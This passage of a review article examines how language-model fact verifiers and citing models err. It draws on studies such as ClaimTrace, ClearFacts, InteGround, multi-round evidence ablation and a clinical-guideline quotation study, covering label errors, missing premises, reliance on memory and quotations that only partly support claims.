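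Rao and Callison-Burch attribute MiniCheck-7B's mistake to the absence of "100C" from the document. This is plausible, but the model outputs no reasons, and one example can't rule out other explanations. The example also can't show that the smaller verifier relied on its conversion rather than on memory. An unnamed liquid that boils at 122F would make a better test, because only a verifier that can convert temperatures would reliably accept a claim of 50C and reject one of 60C.

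### Errors of a small verifier

Rao and Callison-Burch made the 1-billion-parameter verifier, ClaimTrace, by training Gemma 3, an open model from Google, on the traces they had kept. They then sorted its errors on three kinds of text.

The most common error on LLM-AggreFact was lexical overlap bias, or accepting a claim because its words resemble the document's, which affected 5.3% of all examples. In another 4.6%, the verifier failed to combine information from several sentences. *ThinknCheck* gives the same error figures for what appears to be the same verifier, which had a balanced accuracy of 78.1 on the benchmark. If about 22% of its verdicts were wrong, lexical overlap would account for roughly a quarter of its errors.

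On SciFact, the collection of scientific claims, 41.4% of the errors came from overcaution, where ClaimTrace rejected a claim because the document didn't explicitly state every component, as with the 1,000 Genomes claim. Another 32.8% involved negation or time. On the mathematical claims, 43.2% of the errors were in arithmetic, 25.0% came from overcaution and 22.7% from failing to combine information. For example, ClaimTrace rejected the claim that Janet makes $18 a day at the farmers' market, although the document contained all the numbers needed to calculate that amount.

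The SciFact result may be unreliable. In Rao and colleagues' tests, MiniCheck-7B had a balanced accuracy of 50.0 on SciFact, which is chance level. Its macro-F1 of 89.8 in Seo and colleagues' tests, mentioned earlier, came from a small, cleaned sample of that dataset. The gap is so large that the two groups probably set up the test differently, and the setup may have affected ClaimTrace's errors too.

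The mix of errors also depends on the verifier's size. Seo and colleagues classified 68 errors by four larger models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) on a mixture of 14 datasets. The model had missed a detail of the claim in 47.1% of them and misread the evidence in 36.8%. Only five (7.3%) were numerical. These datasets contain fewer calculations than ClaimTrace's mathematical test, but they include financial tables. The arithmetic failures therefore seem to be largely a weakness of small verifiers.

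### Wrong labels and ambiguous claims

In 2025, Seo and colleagues audited 1,749 examples from the eleven LLM-AggreFact datasets, SciFact, Hover and CoverBench, and found the wrong and ambiguous labels described earlier. Their results show how much of the apparent failure on Hover's multi-hop claims and CoverBench's complex claims is due to such labels. The four larger models judged every example, and in about 40% of cases at least one disagreed with the human label. Three LLM judges then checked the reasoning of the models that disagreed for completeness, coherence and soundness. If all three approved, two of the researchers examined the example.

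Of the 344 examples they examined in this way, 276 were mislabelled or ambiguous, and the other 68 were the model errors described above. The corrected and unambiguous examples form a new benchmark called ClearFacts, and the ambiguous ones form GrayFacts. The table shows macro-F1 scores before and after the cleaning for MiniCheck-7B and for o1 with worked examples in its prompt. The "after" scores come from the paper's detailed results and differ by up to about six points from those in its main comparison.

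| Source of examples | o1 before | o1 after | MiniCheck-7B before | MiniCheck-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact | 84.6 | 90.9 | 81.6 | 86.7 |
| Hover | 85.0 | 87.9 | 75.2 | 76.8 |
| CoverBench | 73.6 | 78.5 | 57.2 | 60.0 |

Label errors and ambiguity explain only a small part of the failure on hard claims. Cleaning reduced MiniCheck-7B's shortfall from a perfect score on CoverBench from 42.8 points to 40.0. On both Hover and CoverBench, it removed 6% to 7% of MiniCheck-7B's shortfall and about 19% of o1's. The effect was greater on LLM-AggreFact, where cleaning removed 28% of MiniCheck-7B's shortfall and 41% of o1's. Ambiguity was no more common in the hard datasets either, affecting 8% of the examples from Hover and CoverBench combined and 10% of those from LLM-AggreFact.

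Cleaning also widened o1's lead over MiniCheck-7B, from 16.4 to 18.5 points on CoverBench and from 9.8 to 11.1 on Hover. But the procedure may favour o1, because the researchers looked for mistakes only where at least one of four large models disagreed with a label, and one of the four, o3-mini, is closely related to o1. They would have missed any wrong label that all four models agreed with, even if MiniCheck-7B had classified the example correctly. The true effect of bad labels on MiniCheck-7B's scores may be larger than 6% to 7%, though it would have to be many times larger to explain a 40-point shortfall.

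A verifier can also lose marks for a valid inference when the label is wrong. In one AggreFact-CNN example, a reader must know that "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club. An annotator who didn't know this might mark the summary as unsupported, and a verifier that only compared names would then score as correct. The sample from this dataset had 47 claims labelled unsupported. The audit changed at least 15 of them to supported, and only 21 unsupported claims remained after the ambiguous ones were removed. AggreFact-CNN is also where Rao and Callison-Burch found the most synthesis. The boiling-point example might have ended up in GrayFacts, because the document doesn't explain how to convert Fahrenheit to Celsius.

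In the audit, at least one model disagreed with the label on about 700 of the 1,749 examples, and 276 of these (39%) were mislabelled or ambiguous. If the 6,300 traces that Rao and Callison-Burch discarded were similar, a large share of them were bad examples rather than hard ones. The comparison is loose because Rao and Callison-Burch used one smaller model and didn't filter out unclear claims first. For similar reasons, Seo and colleagues warn against applying their overall rate of 16% bad examples to the original datasets.

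Even this rate changed how the verifiers ranked. When the general models had no worked examples in their prompts, MiniCheck-7B ranked second of nine verifiers before the cleaning and fifth after it. On GrayFacts, scored against the original labels, it came first with a macro-F1 of 30.9, while o1 scored 9.4. The researchers suggest that the general models did badly because the source datasets label ambiguous cases differently. The way GrayFacts examples were selected is probably a stronger reason, since an example could be included only if a large general model had disagreed with its label.

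## Removing a premise: the InteGround test

In LLM-AggreFact, supported and unsupported claims come with different documents, so it is hard to tell why a verifier failed on a particular claim. A more controlled test keeps the claim and changes only the evidence. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) removed information from the evidence, then compared predictions from an earlier generation of models with human judgments of whether the remaining evidence was sufficient. In InteGround, released in September 2025, Cheng and colleagues applied the idea to claims that depend on several facts together.

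### How the test works

InteGround has 1,625 claims from four datasets.

| Dataset | Claims | Kind of claim | Average number of facts or passages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 340 | General science statements | 4.5 |
| WiCE | 285 | Wikipedia sentences | 2.8 |
| HotpotQA | 500 | Multi-hop questions, reworded as claims | 3.4 |
| MuSiQue | 500 | Questions made by chaining simpler ones, reworded as claims | 3.4 |

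A language model merged each HotpotQA and MuSiQue question with its correct answer to form a statement. The researchers kept only the WiCE claims labelled as supported. The full evidence is therefore meant to support every claim, and a verifier that had learned the facts in training could accept the claims without using the evidence.

Each claim comes with four sets of evidence:

- The complete set has all the facts needed and nothing else.
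- The redundant set adds some irrelevant facts.
- The incomplete set is a random selection of the needed facts, with at least one missing.
- The uninformative set is a random mixture that lacks at least one needed fact and includes at least one irrelevant one.

A verifier should accept the claim when the evidence is complete or redundant, and reject it when the evidence is incomplete or uninformative. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in each condition. The language models had instructions to base their answers only on the evidence.

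One EntailmentBank claim is that the northern hemisphere will have the most sunlight in summer. In slightly simpler words, its complete evidence is:

1. The northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of the earth.
2. A hemisphere of the earth is a place.
3. If a place is in summer, it will have the most sunlight.

The claim follows from these three facts. A program that only matched words would also accept it, because facts 1 and 3 contain all its important words. Without fact 2, the claim no longer strictly follows, but the program would still accept it.

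Cheng and colleagues' incomplete set for this claim left out more, keeping only fact 1. Matching should fail here too, because the evidence no longer mentions summer or sunlight. Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3 Sonnet still accepted the claim, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an NLI model rejected it. Claude 3 Sonnet also accepted it when the only evidence was three facts about the meaning of words such as "sunshine".

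### Errors in both directions

In the table, the first number in each pair is the percentage of complete sets the verifier accepted, and the second is the percentage of incomplete sets it rejected.

| Verifier | EntailmentBank | WiCE | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9 / 18.8 | 87.4 / 28.4 | 82.8 / 55.0 | 40.0 / 84.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.4 / 26.5 | 83.2 / 49.1 | 87.8 / 69.2 | 58.6 / 84.6 |
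| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.7 / 16.8 | 83.2 / 67.0 | 86.6 / 65.4 | 47.6 / 86.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3 / 67.9 | 44.2 / 97.2 | 67.0 / 95.0 | 31.4 / 98.4 |
| GPT-4o | 97.4 / 34.4 | 68.4 / 85.3 | 82.2 / 74.8 | 48.0 / 84.2 |
| NLI-xlarge | 87.1 / 79.4 | 54.7 / 96.1 | 82.2 / 90.2 | 47.6 / 94.8 |
| NLI-xxlarge | 76.8 / 83.5 | 45.6 / 97.5 | 82.2 / 93.2 | 43.6 / 98.0 |

On EntailmentBank, most of the language models accepted nearly every complete set and most of the incomplete ones. On MuSiQue they made the opposite mistake, rejecting complete sets. GPT-4o rejected 84.2% of the incomplete sets but recognised only 48.0% of the complete ones. Its balanced accuracy over these two conditions is 66 on both datasets, despite the reversal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the strictest language model on all four datasets and accepted less than a third of MuSiQue's complete sets.

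Irrelevant facts did much less harm than missing ones. Adding them to the complete EntailmentBank evidence changed GPT-4o's accuracy only from 97.4% to 97.1%.

The two NLI models rejected at least 79% of the incomplete sets in every dataset. NLI-xlarge has an average balanced accuracy of 79 across the four datasets, compared with 73 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 72 for GPT-4o. An NLI model was the worst at logic in REVEAL, but InteGround's pairs of facts and claims are closer to the data NLI models are trained on.

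NLI models have more trouble when they read one passage at a time. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) scored each passage separately on whether it entailed an answer. On SQuAD, where one paragraph is enough, the scores separated useful paragraphs from distractors with an AUC of 0.951 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). On HotpotQA, even a lenient threshold rejected 84% of the needed paragraphs that contained the answer. If a conclusion takes two paragraphs to support, neither entails it alone, so a filter that judges each paragraph correctly can still discard all the evidence.

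### Why verifiers reject complete evidence

Some of the MuSiQue rejections may be correct. One example claim in Cheng and colleagues' paper is that the makers of the Acura Legend and the Scion xB, together with Nissan, opened US assembly plants in 1981. The evidence identifies the makers as Honda and Toyota, but it dates the plants to a decade after the 1973 oil crisis and mentions 1981 as the year of some export restraints. A careful reader would not conclude that the plants opened in 1981, yet a verifier that rejects the claim is marked wrong.

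MuSiQue's evidence also consists of whole paragraphs, which are harder to use than EntailmentBank's short sentences. *IterCOMP* (Yun and Kim, 2026) replaced the paragraphs with one short question and answer for each hop, and asked GPT-4o whether these were enough to answer the original question. GPT-4o judged 74.0% of the full sets sufficient, compared with 48.0% in InteGround. Paragraphs and doubtful labels therefore probably account for some of its rejections in InteGround. It still rejected about a quarter of the full sets in *IterCOMP*, and the share grew with the number of hops.

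It also recognised 97.8% of Yun and Kim's partial sets, compared with 84.2% of the incomplete sets in InteGround. This comparison is less informative because the sets were incomplete in different ways. Yun and Kim's partial sets always stopped before the last hop, so the answer to the question was missing. In InteGround, the claim already contains the answer, and the missing fact can come from any step of the reasoning.

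A system can also reject complete evidence because of the software around the model. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, looked at 34 claims that their system had labelled "not enough information" although the reference label was decisive. The model had received the complete annotated evidence for 33 of them. It had abstained on 15 of these and reached a verdict on the other 18, but automatic checks overturned those verdicts. For one claim about Labor Day, the model correctly wrote in its reasoning that the evidence refuted the claim but entered "supported" as its verdict. The checks found no passage marked as supporting the claim and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

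### Do models fill the gaps from memory?

Cheng and colleagues attribute the opposite error, accepting incomplete evidence, to parametric knowledge. In their explanation, a language model that already learned the claim in training supplies the missing premise itself. The differences between datasets fit this explanation. Llama 3.1 8B rejected 18.8% of incomplete sets on EntailmentBank, which covers general science that appears often in training data, and 84.0% on MuSiQue, whose claims combine less familiar facts. But the datasets also differ in the length and style of their evidence, and Cheng and colleagues did not measure which claims each model had already learned.

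Accepting a claim with a missing premise can also be reasonable. Readers already know that a hemisphere is a place, and TAC's guidelines, described earlier, let them combine a text with background knowledge. InteGround removes facts at random, so some of its incomplete sets lack only a trivial premise, while others lack a fact essential to the claim. The 18.8% therefore includes both real errors and defensible verdicts, in unknown proportions. Accepting the claim from fact 1 alone is a real error even under TAC's looser rule, because almost all the support comes from background knowledge.

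Human checks of a similar dataset give a rough idea of how often such labels are wrong. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026), two annotators examined 250 pieces of evidence that an automatic procedure had selected as related to a scientific claim but insufficient to settle it. The annotators agreed that 89.2% were insufficient. The rest settled the claim, or were ambiguous or invalid. Wrong labels are probably more common in EntailmentBank, where many premises are as obvious as fact 2.

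The wording of the prompt also matters. When Cheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to check explicitly whether the evidence was relevant, complete and free of repetition, it rejected 62.9% of the incomplete EntailmentBank sets, up from 34.4%. It must therefore have been able to detect many of the gaps it had missed. The stricter prompt also lowered its accuracy on complete sets, from 97.4% to 88.2% on EntailmentBank and from 68.4% to 49.8% on WiCE.

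A cleaner test of the memory explanation would use invented facts, such as those in the ferry text, which no model can have learned. Suppose we removed the text's first sentence, which names the *Ulla* as the only ship on the Skarvik route. The claim that the route's ship has room for 40 cars would no longer follow. A model that still accepted the claim would have to be matching words or assuming that the *Ulla* serves the route.

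In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) ran a similar experiment with school mathematics problems, adding to each a premise that the problem did not support. Some premises supplied a number to calculate with, such as the price a character called Jones charges per item. Others were no help, such as the state where Jones was born. When the premise was the birthplace, a model replied that it could not work out the total because the problem had no financial information. But when the premise was a made-up price of $3, it multiplied by 14 and answered $42 without comment. Four small open models pointed out missing information 8 to 30 points less often when the premise was usable.

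No model could have remembered Jones's prices, so models can build on an unsupported fact for reasons other than memory. However, the person asking had stated the premise, and the prompt did not tell the models to reject premises added in the question. Madiraju accepts that using the premise in the calculation is a legitimate reading of the question.

The same objection applies to a second experiment, in which the models accepted 78% to 99% of worked solutions from which a necessary calculation had been deleted. Madiraju considers this defensible too when a reader can reconstruct the missing step, because the models had to judge whether the answer followed, not whether every step was written out.

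### Removing evidence over several rounds

InteGround removes evidence once and does not identify which facts the verifier used. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (September 2026) had each verifier name the sentences it based its verdict on. They deleted those sentences, asked for a new verdict on the same claim, and repeated this for four rounds. The study uses only claims that the original evidence supports or refutes, so a verifier that relied on the evidence should switch to "not enough information" once it is gone.

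The researchers counted the original label as correct in every round. If *a*₀ is the accuracy before any deletion and *a*ᵣ is the accuracy after round *r*, the share of accuracy lost is 1 − *a*ᵣ/*a*₀. Ideally, this share reaches 100% after the first round. The table shows the results on FEVER, a large set of claims to be checked against Wikipedia.

| Verifier | Accuracy with all evidence | Share lost after round 1 | Share lost after round 4 |
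|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 54.9% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 75.2% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.2% | 67.0% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 43.8% | 67.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard fine-tuning | 96.2% | 10.8% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with REAL | 95.7% | 99.1% | 100.0% |

After four rounds, the untrained Llama model still gave the original label for about 27% of the claims. Deng and colleagues conclude that current models rely more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence, but this is too strong for Gemini and Qwen, which had lost over 95% of their accuracy by the fourth round. The first round is also hard to interpret, because the four untrained models had named only 65% to 70% of the annotated evidence sentences. The rest stayed in the text, and a verifier that kept its verdict may have relied on them.

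Llama's results on other subjects fit the memory explanation better. By the fourth round it had lost 93% of its accuracy on scientific and COVID-19 claims, compared with 68% on FEVER, whose Wikipedia facts it is more likely to know. Wikipedia articles may also repeat their facts more often, so more usable evidence would remain.

The standard fine-tuned model shows how training can make the problem worse. It was trained on claims paired with the evidence that settled them, so none of its examples had "not enough information" as the right answer. After four rounds it still gave the original label for about 86% of the claims. These verdicts may come from memory. They may also come from the wording of the claims, since Qiu and colleagues point out that earlier researchers found a classifier could partly solve FEVER without reading any evidence.

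REAL, Deng and colleagues' own training method, shows the model each claim twice. The model must give the correct label and name the evidence when it sees the full text, and answer "not enough information" when the evidence sentences are removed. Because FEVER's annotators did not mark every relevant sentence, three other language models first voted on which further sentences to count as evidence.

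Although the researchers trained the model only on FEVER, it also lost 92% to 96% of its accuracy after the first round on three other datasets. They report that ordinary accuracy did not fall, which is true compared with the untrained model. But on climate claims with all the evidence present, the REAL model was right on 74.9% and the standard fine-tuned model on 84.5%.

Deng and colleagues also looked inside the Llama model for signs that it relied on memory. As the prompt contained less evidence, the model's internal state moved closer to its state when judging the claim with no evidence, and REAL reduced this movement on most datasets. This only weakly supports the memory explanation, because a prompt with less evidence is also more like a prompt with none.

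REAL's training removes all the annotated evidence at once, so it does not teach a model to notice when a single necessary fact is missing. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to testing this, with multi-hop questions in which an irrelevant fact replaces a key one. Llama 3.1 8B still answered 56.6% of these questions. Training on matched pairs of sufficient and insufficient evidence reduced this to 18.1%.

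The matching was essential. When the sufficient examples were all multi-hop questions and the insufficient ones all single-hop, the model apparently learned to recognise the type of question. It answered 63.4% of the multi-hop questions that lacked a key fact and refused 61.7% of the single-hop questions it could have answered. Qiu and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a verifier trained with a fixed placeholder wherever evidence was missing. The verifier recognised every placeholder in the test, but none of the 54 cases in which people had confirmed that related evidence was insufficient.

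### Claims with one wrong part

A verifier can also go wrong when the evidence is complete but one part of the claim conflicts with it. Liu, Rao and colleagues tested newer models in *When Verification Fails* (April 2026) on what they call compositionally infeasible claims, where the most prominent part is correct and the error is in a less prominent part or in how the parts combine.

One example uses the report of a breast cancer trial that was open only to Japanese women with a particular type of cancer and a tumour larger than 2 cm. The claim gives the cancer type and tumour size correctly but says that women from any country and of any ethnic background could join. A verifier that checked only the medical criteria would accept it.

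To create these claims, GPT-5-mini started from a supported claim and listed five facts from its source. It then wrote three statements that each combined at least two of the facts, and drew three broader conclusions from those statements. It changed one statement or conclusion without changing the five facts, and wrote a new claim containing the error. One of the researchers checked the results and kept 583 claims about clinical trials, scientific tables and charts. In the table, the first number is the percentage of ordinary unsupported claims that the model rejected, and the second is the percentage of compositionally infeasible claims that it rejected.

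| Model | Clinical trials | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1 / 88.7 | 93.0 / 91.0 | 92.5 / 87.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6 / 86.2 | 92.5 / 89.5 | 94.8 / 83.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.1 / 84.7 | 92.0 / 82.5 | 84.5 / 73.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6 / 73.9 | 89.0 / 74.0 | 87.3 / 60.6 |

The pattern persists in these newer models, but the size of the drop varies a lot. Gemini 3.0 Flash lost up to 27 points and GPT-5.4 at most 5. With about 200 claims of each kind, a 5-point drop could be due to chance, although all three of GPT-5.4's results are in the same direction. These claims also conflict with the evidence, whereas an incomplete InteGround set is only missing a premise. GPT-5.4's good scores therefore don't show that it would notice a missing premise.

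Liu and colleagues conclude that models check the most prominent part of a claim and stop. But a model that checked every part and made more mistakes on the subtle ones should also score lower. Also, not all the claims require combining facts, since a single eligibility rule is enough to refute the one about the trial.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the difficulty is combining facts. Giving the models a list of the five relevant facts did not consistently help, so finding them was probably not the main obstacle. Adding statements that combined those facts raised accuracy in all three areas. When also given the broader conclusions, the models scored almost perfectly on trials and tables, but by then they only had to compare the claim with a correct conclusion.

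Some of the differences between models reflect how strict they are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected most of the infeasible claims, but it accepted only 75.7% of the supported claims about trials and 52.6% of those about charts. When Liu and colleagues told Gemini 3.0 Flash to reject any claim with an unsupported part, it caught more of the infeasible claims but wrongly rejected more of the supported ones, which brought its balance of errors close to Claude's. Training Qwen3-8B on compositional examples also made it reject more claims, but didn't improve its reasoning.

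## Clinical answers backed by verbatim quotes

In the tests so far, researchers chose the evidence and a model judged whether it was enough. A model that writes an answer with citations has to choose the evidence itself. To support the third ferry claim, "The ship on the Skarvik route has room for 40 cars", it has to quote two sentences. The obvious one is "The *Ulla* has room for 40 cars", but the model also needs the one that identifies the *Ulla* as the ship on that route.

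In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured how often models quote too little in medical answers. They had fourteen models answer questions from four American clinical guidelines on blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and preventing heart disease. Most models copied accurately, but their quotations often supported only part of the claim.

### From a claim to full support

GPT-4o-mini wrote the 222 questions, three for each of 74 subsections of the guidelines. Each set has one factual question, one about a described patient, and one about how to discuss a decision with a patient. Some answers therefore need a small inference. For example, to categorize a man whose blood pressure is 145/90, the model has to apply a threshold to his reading.

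All fourteen models worked from the same evidence. For each question, another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read short summaries of the guideline sections and picked about four sections. In tests, its selection included the section the question was based on about 92% of the time. The models were prompted to answer in two or three short sentences, with a short verbatim quotation after each claim.

Software then removed the quotations and split the answer into sentences, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked out the sentences that made a clinical claim. Each claim went through four checks:

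1. Does a quotation follow the claim? A quotation counts only for the nearest claim before it.
2. Is at least one of these quotations verbatim? The code ignores differences in capitals, symbols and formatting, and allows a cut marked by an ellipsis.
3. Do the verbatim quotations support at least part of the claim?
4. Do they support all of it?

DeepSeek-V4-Flash was also the LLM judge for the last two checks. It received the question, the claim and the quotations, but not the rest of the guidelines. The table shows the percentage of each model's claims that passed each check.

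| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 658 | 536 | 345 |
| Quotation attached | 98.0% | 99.8% | 74.8% |
| Verbatim quotation | 98.0% | 98.3% | 56.5% |
| At least partial support | 97.7% | 98.3% | 47.0% |
| Full support | 37.1% | 75.6% | 24.9% |

Nearly all of Opus 5's claims passed every check but the last. It attached a verbatim quotation to 645 of its 658 claims, and the quotations supported at least part of 643 claims but fully supported only 244. GPT-5.4 copied quotations about as reliably, and its quotations fully supported its claims twice as often. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, lost claims at every check.

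Other large models performed similarly to Opus 5. Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all attached verbatim quotations to at least 90% of their claims but fully supported only 33% to 36%. GPT-5-mini had the best result, at 78.3%. Opus 5's score of 37.1% is slightly low, since it scored 43.4% and 43.2% when the researchers repeated the experiment, but GPT-5.4 also did a little better in both repeats.

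### What the quotations leave out

Zhang and colleagues sorted the claims without full support into four failure modes. The first example below comes from an answer by Opus 5, and the others illustrate the definitions. The last column gives counts for the 401 Opus 5 claims that had a verbatim quotation but not full support.

| Failure mode | Example | Opus 5 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | The quotation recommends 81 mg of aspirin a day to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The claim adds that treatment starts at 12 weeks of pregnancy. | 347 |
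| Strength inflation | The quotation says that doctors may consider a drug. The claim says that they should prescribe it. | 40 |
| Scope inflation | The quotation is about patients with diabetes. The claim is about all patients. | 9 |
| Causal upgrade | The quotation reports that two things occur together. The claim says that one causes the other. | 5 |

Additions make up 87% of the failures, both for Opus 5 and for the fourteen models together. The judge found that only two of 7,049 claims contradicted their quotations. That doesn't show that the rest are true, because a claim can include a false detail that its quotations don't mention.

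Some of the additions are close to inferences. GLM-5.2 wrote that high-intensity statins can lower LDL cholesterol by at least 50%, and quoted a sentence saying that two statins can achieve "high-intensity" reductions. Doctors define high-intensity statin treatment as treatment that lowers LDL cholesterol by at least 50%, so a specialist could infer the figure from the quotation. Other readers would need a second quotation with the definition. The judge's instructions require quotations to support every point directly and explicitly, so a valid inference may count as a failure.

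Longer claims contain more details to support, and Opus 5 writes longer claims than GPT-5.4. The table shows how often each model fully supported claims of different lengths, counting only claims with a verbatim quotation. The number of claims is in brackets.

| Length of claim | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 words | 59.3% (108) | 81.0% (195) |
| 25 to 34 words | 42.6% (202) | 76.4% (178) |
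| 35 words or more | 28.1% (335) | 72.1% (154) |

Length explains only a small part of the difference between the two models. If Opus 5 had written the same mix of lengths as GPT-5.4 and kept its own success rate at each length, its overall rate would have risen from 37.8% to 44.5%, still far below GPT-5.4's 76.9%.

The amount of quoted text doesn't explain Opus 5's low score either. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both quoted about 1.2 characters for every character of their claims, but Gemini fully supported 73.5% of its claims. Gemini must have chosen more useful passages or written claims that stayed closer to them.

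### How far the judges agreed

These results depend on the judge, so two of the researchers labelled 70 claims without seeing its verdicts. Their agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.85. Their agreement with the judge was 0.86 for one and 0.81 for the other.

In every disagreement, the judge was stricter than the researcher. Both researchers accepted all 30 claims that the judge rated fully supported. Of the 30 it rated partly supported, one researcher considered 4 fully supported and the other 5. If the judge was too strict at the same rate with Opus 5's partly supported claims, the model's true score would be about 45% to 47%, not 37%. This is a rough estimate because the 30 claims came from several models.

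Two other models also judged all the claims. GPT-5-mini's judgments mostly matched DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. It rated 38.9% of Opus 5's claims with verbatim quotations as fully supported, compared with 76.3% of GPT-5.4's. Grok 4.3 was stricter, rating 29.6% and 64.1% as fully supported. The percentages vary by judge, but all three put GPT-5.4 about 35 to 39 points ahead.

### Searching the same sections again

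An unsupported addition could be a detail the model invented, or one that the guidelines contain but the model didn't quote. To find out which was more common, Zhang and colleagues took the partly supported claims whose fault was such an addition and searched for better quotations. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the question, the claim and all the sections the original model had read, and asked it to copy out passages that together supported the whole claim. Code then checked that the passages were verbatim.

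Opus 5 had 345 such claims, and the search found supporting passages for 316 of them. With the 244 claims that already had full support, that makes 560 of 658, or 85.1%. The same search raised GPT-5.4's share from 75.6% to 92.7%.

Haiku 4.5 rose only from 24.9% to 38.6%, but the search covered only claims that already had partial support from a verbatim quotation. This excluded the 43.5% of Haiku 4.5's claims that had no verbatim quotation, so the result doesn't show whether the guidelines support them.

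*Citation Failure* (2025) distinguishes response failures, where the answer is invalid, from citation failures, where the answer is valid but the evidence is incomplete. Most of Opus 5's failures seem to be citation failures, since the search found the missing evidence for 79% of the claims that had a verbatim quotation but not full support. Much of the gap between 98.0% and 37.1% therefore seems to come from choosing too little evidence, not from making claims that are false or that the guidelines can't support.

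But the 85.1% is probably too high. The researchers don't report having people check whether the recovered passages support the claims. They also didn't run the search on claims known to lack support, which would have shown how often it finds support that isn't there. For each model, the search succeeded on 87% to 98% of the claims it tried, which could mean that the evidence was nearly always available or that the search accepted weak evidence. InteGround showed that language models often accept incomplete evidence. Even if half of the 316 recoveries were wrong, though, Opus 5's score would be 61%, well above 37.1%. *Citation Failure* avoids this uncertainty by using questions with known answers and known evidence.

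Finding a passage also doesn't show that Opus 5 used it. The advice to start this aspirin treatment at 12 weeks is widely published, so the model could have written the claim from parametric knowledge and then searched for a quotation that roughly matched.

The difference between 98.0% and 37.1% also doesn't measure how much worse models are at inference than at quotation, because many of the missing details may be stated outright elsewhere in the section. Supporting the aspirin claim may take only a second quotation with the starting date, which would be two cases of surface grounding. The researchers don't report how many claims needed a conclusion that no passage states.

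The prompt's wording explains some of the missing evidence. The original prompt asked for a "SHORT" passage. When the researchers asked instead for a passage that supports every point of the claim, the quotations became 27% longer on average. Opus 5's score rose from 37.1% to 54.0%, and GPT-5.4's rose from 75.6% to 88.2%. Opus 5 still left over 40% of its claims without full support. The new prompt kept the limit of two or three sentences, which may have encouraged models to pack several facts into each sentence.

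### How reliably models copy

Copying is the easy part for most of the fourteen models. Eleven of them copied at least 94% of their quotations correctly. All 1,065 of Opus 5's quotations passed the check, and 99.5% matched the guideline character for character.

The other three models were much less reliable. Only 66.2% of GPT-4.1-mini's quotations passed, along with 69.0% of Haiku 4.5's and 78.8% of GLM-4.7-Flash's. Without the allowance for formatting and ellipses, Haiku 4.5's figure would be 44.8%. All three are lightweight, but small models can copy well, since GPT-5-mini got 99.1% of its quotations right.

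Some failures at the first check came from where the model placed its quotations rather than from an inability to copy text. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put all its quotations at the end of the answer, so most of its claims had none directly after them. If each quotation could count for the three claims before it, the share of claims with a quotation would rise from 49.6% to 83.5%. Haiku 4.5 often used quotations in place of its own words, so sentence fragments remained when the software removed the quotations. This is one reason only 345 of its 792 sentences counted as claims.

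Copying was also unreliable in a second study from September 2026. In *Reading Is Not Leaking*, Al Ameen (2026) tested whether models could infer private facts about sixteen invented companies from their public records. Four models read all of each company's records and answered up to 128 questions, such as whether an acquisition was pending. They had to support their answers with exact quotations.

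A blind audit then checked whether the quotations established the answer. Al Ameen repeated the test after adding 64 articles and interviews that gave many of the answers in plain prose. In the table, the first number in each pair is from the original records and the second is from the records plus the added material.

| Model | Cited answers with only verbatim quotations | Correct answers with verbatim quotations that established them |
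|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% / 100% | 65% / 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92% / 93% | 30% / 74% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79% / 84% | 27% / 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% / 52% | 3% / 48% |

The right-hand column resembles Opus 5's result, but the main cause is different. Companies rarely publish that nobody is acquiring them, so the original records often contained no evidence for the right answer. A model could still guess "no" correctly and attach a real quotation that didn't bear on the question. In one case, the answer was that the company was not preparing to raise money, the quotation was about last year's accounts, and the records contained nothing better to quote.

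All four models did much better once the articles stated the answers. This fits the idea that models cite well when one passage matches the claim. But the articles also changed which questions the models got right, so the two numbers in each pair come from different sets of answers.

*Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, a larger study by Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), tested five models on 61,514 claims collected from fact-checkers. All five were less accurate on claims phrased as facts than on claims phrased as opinions (64.8% and 78.8% for GPT-4o). The models judged every claim from memory, with no source to compare it with, so the results can't show whether checking a quotation against its source is easy. The study also marks the claims that contain a quotation but doesn't report a separate error rate for them.

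### The 2024 experiment: from quotations to conclusions

Two years before the clinical study, Worledge and colleagues measured what happens to citations as an answer moves away from its sources. GPT-4 answered questions by stringing together word-for-word quotations from source passages. It then rewrote each answer in three ways:

- The paraphrased version gave the same information in different words.
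- The entailed version could leave out details and draw conclusions, but could not add anything that didn't follow from the quotations.
- The abstractive version could also add information with no citation.

All versions started from the same quotations, so differences between them mostly reflect the rewriting. Thirty-one crowd workers rated answers to 480 questions, including ordinary web searches, medical questions and questions that needed several steps of reasoning.

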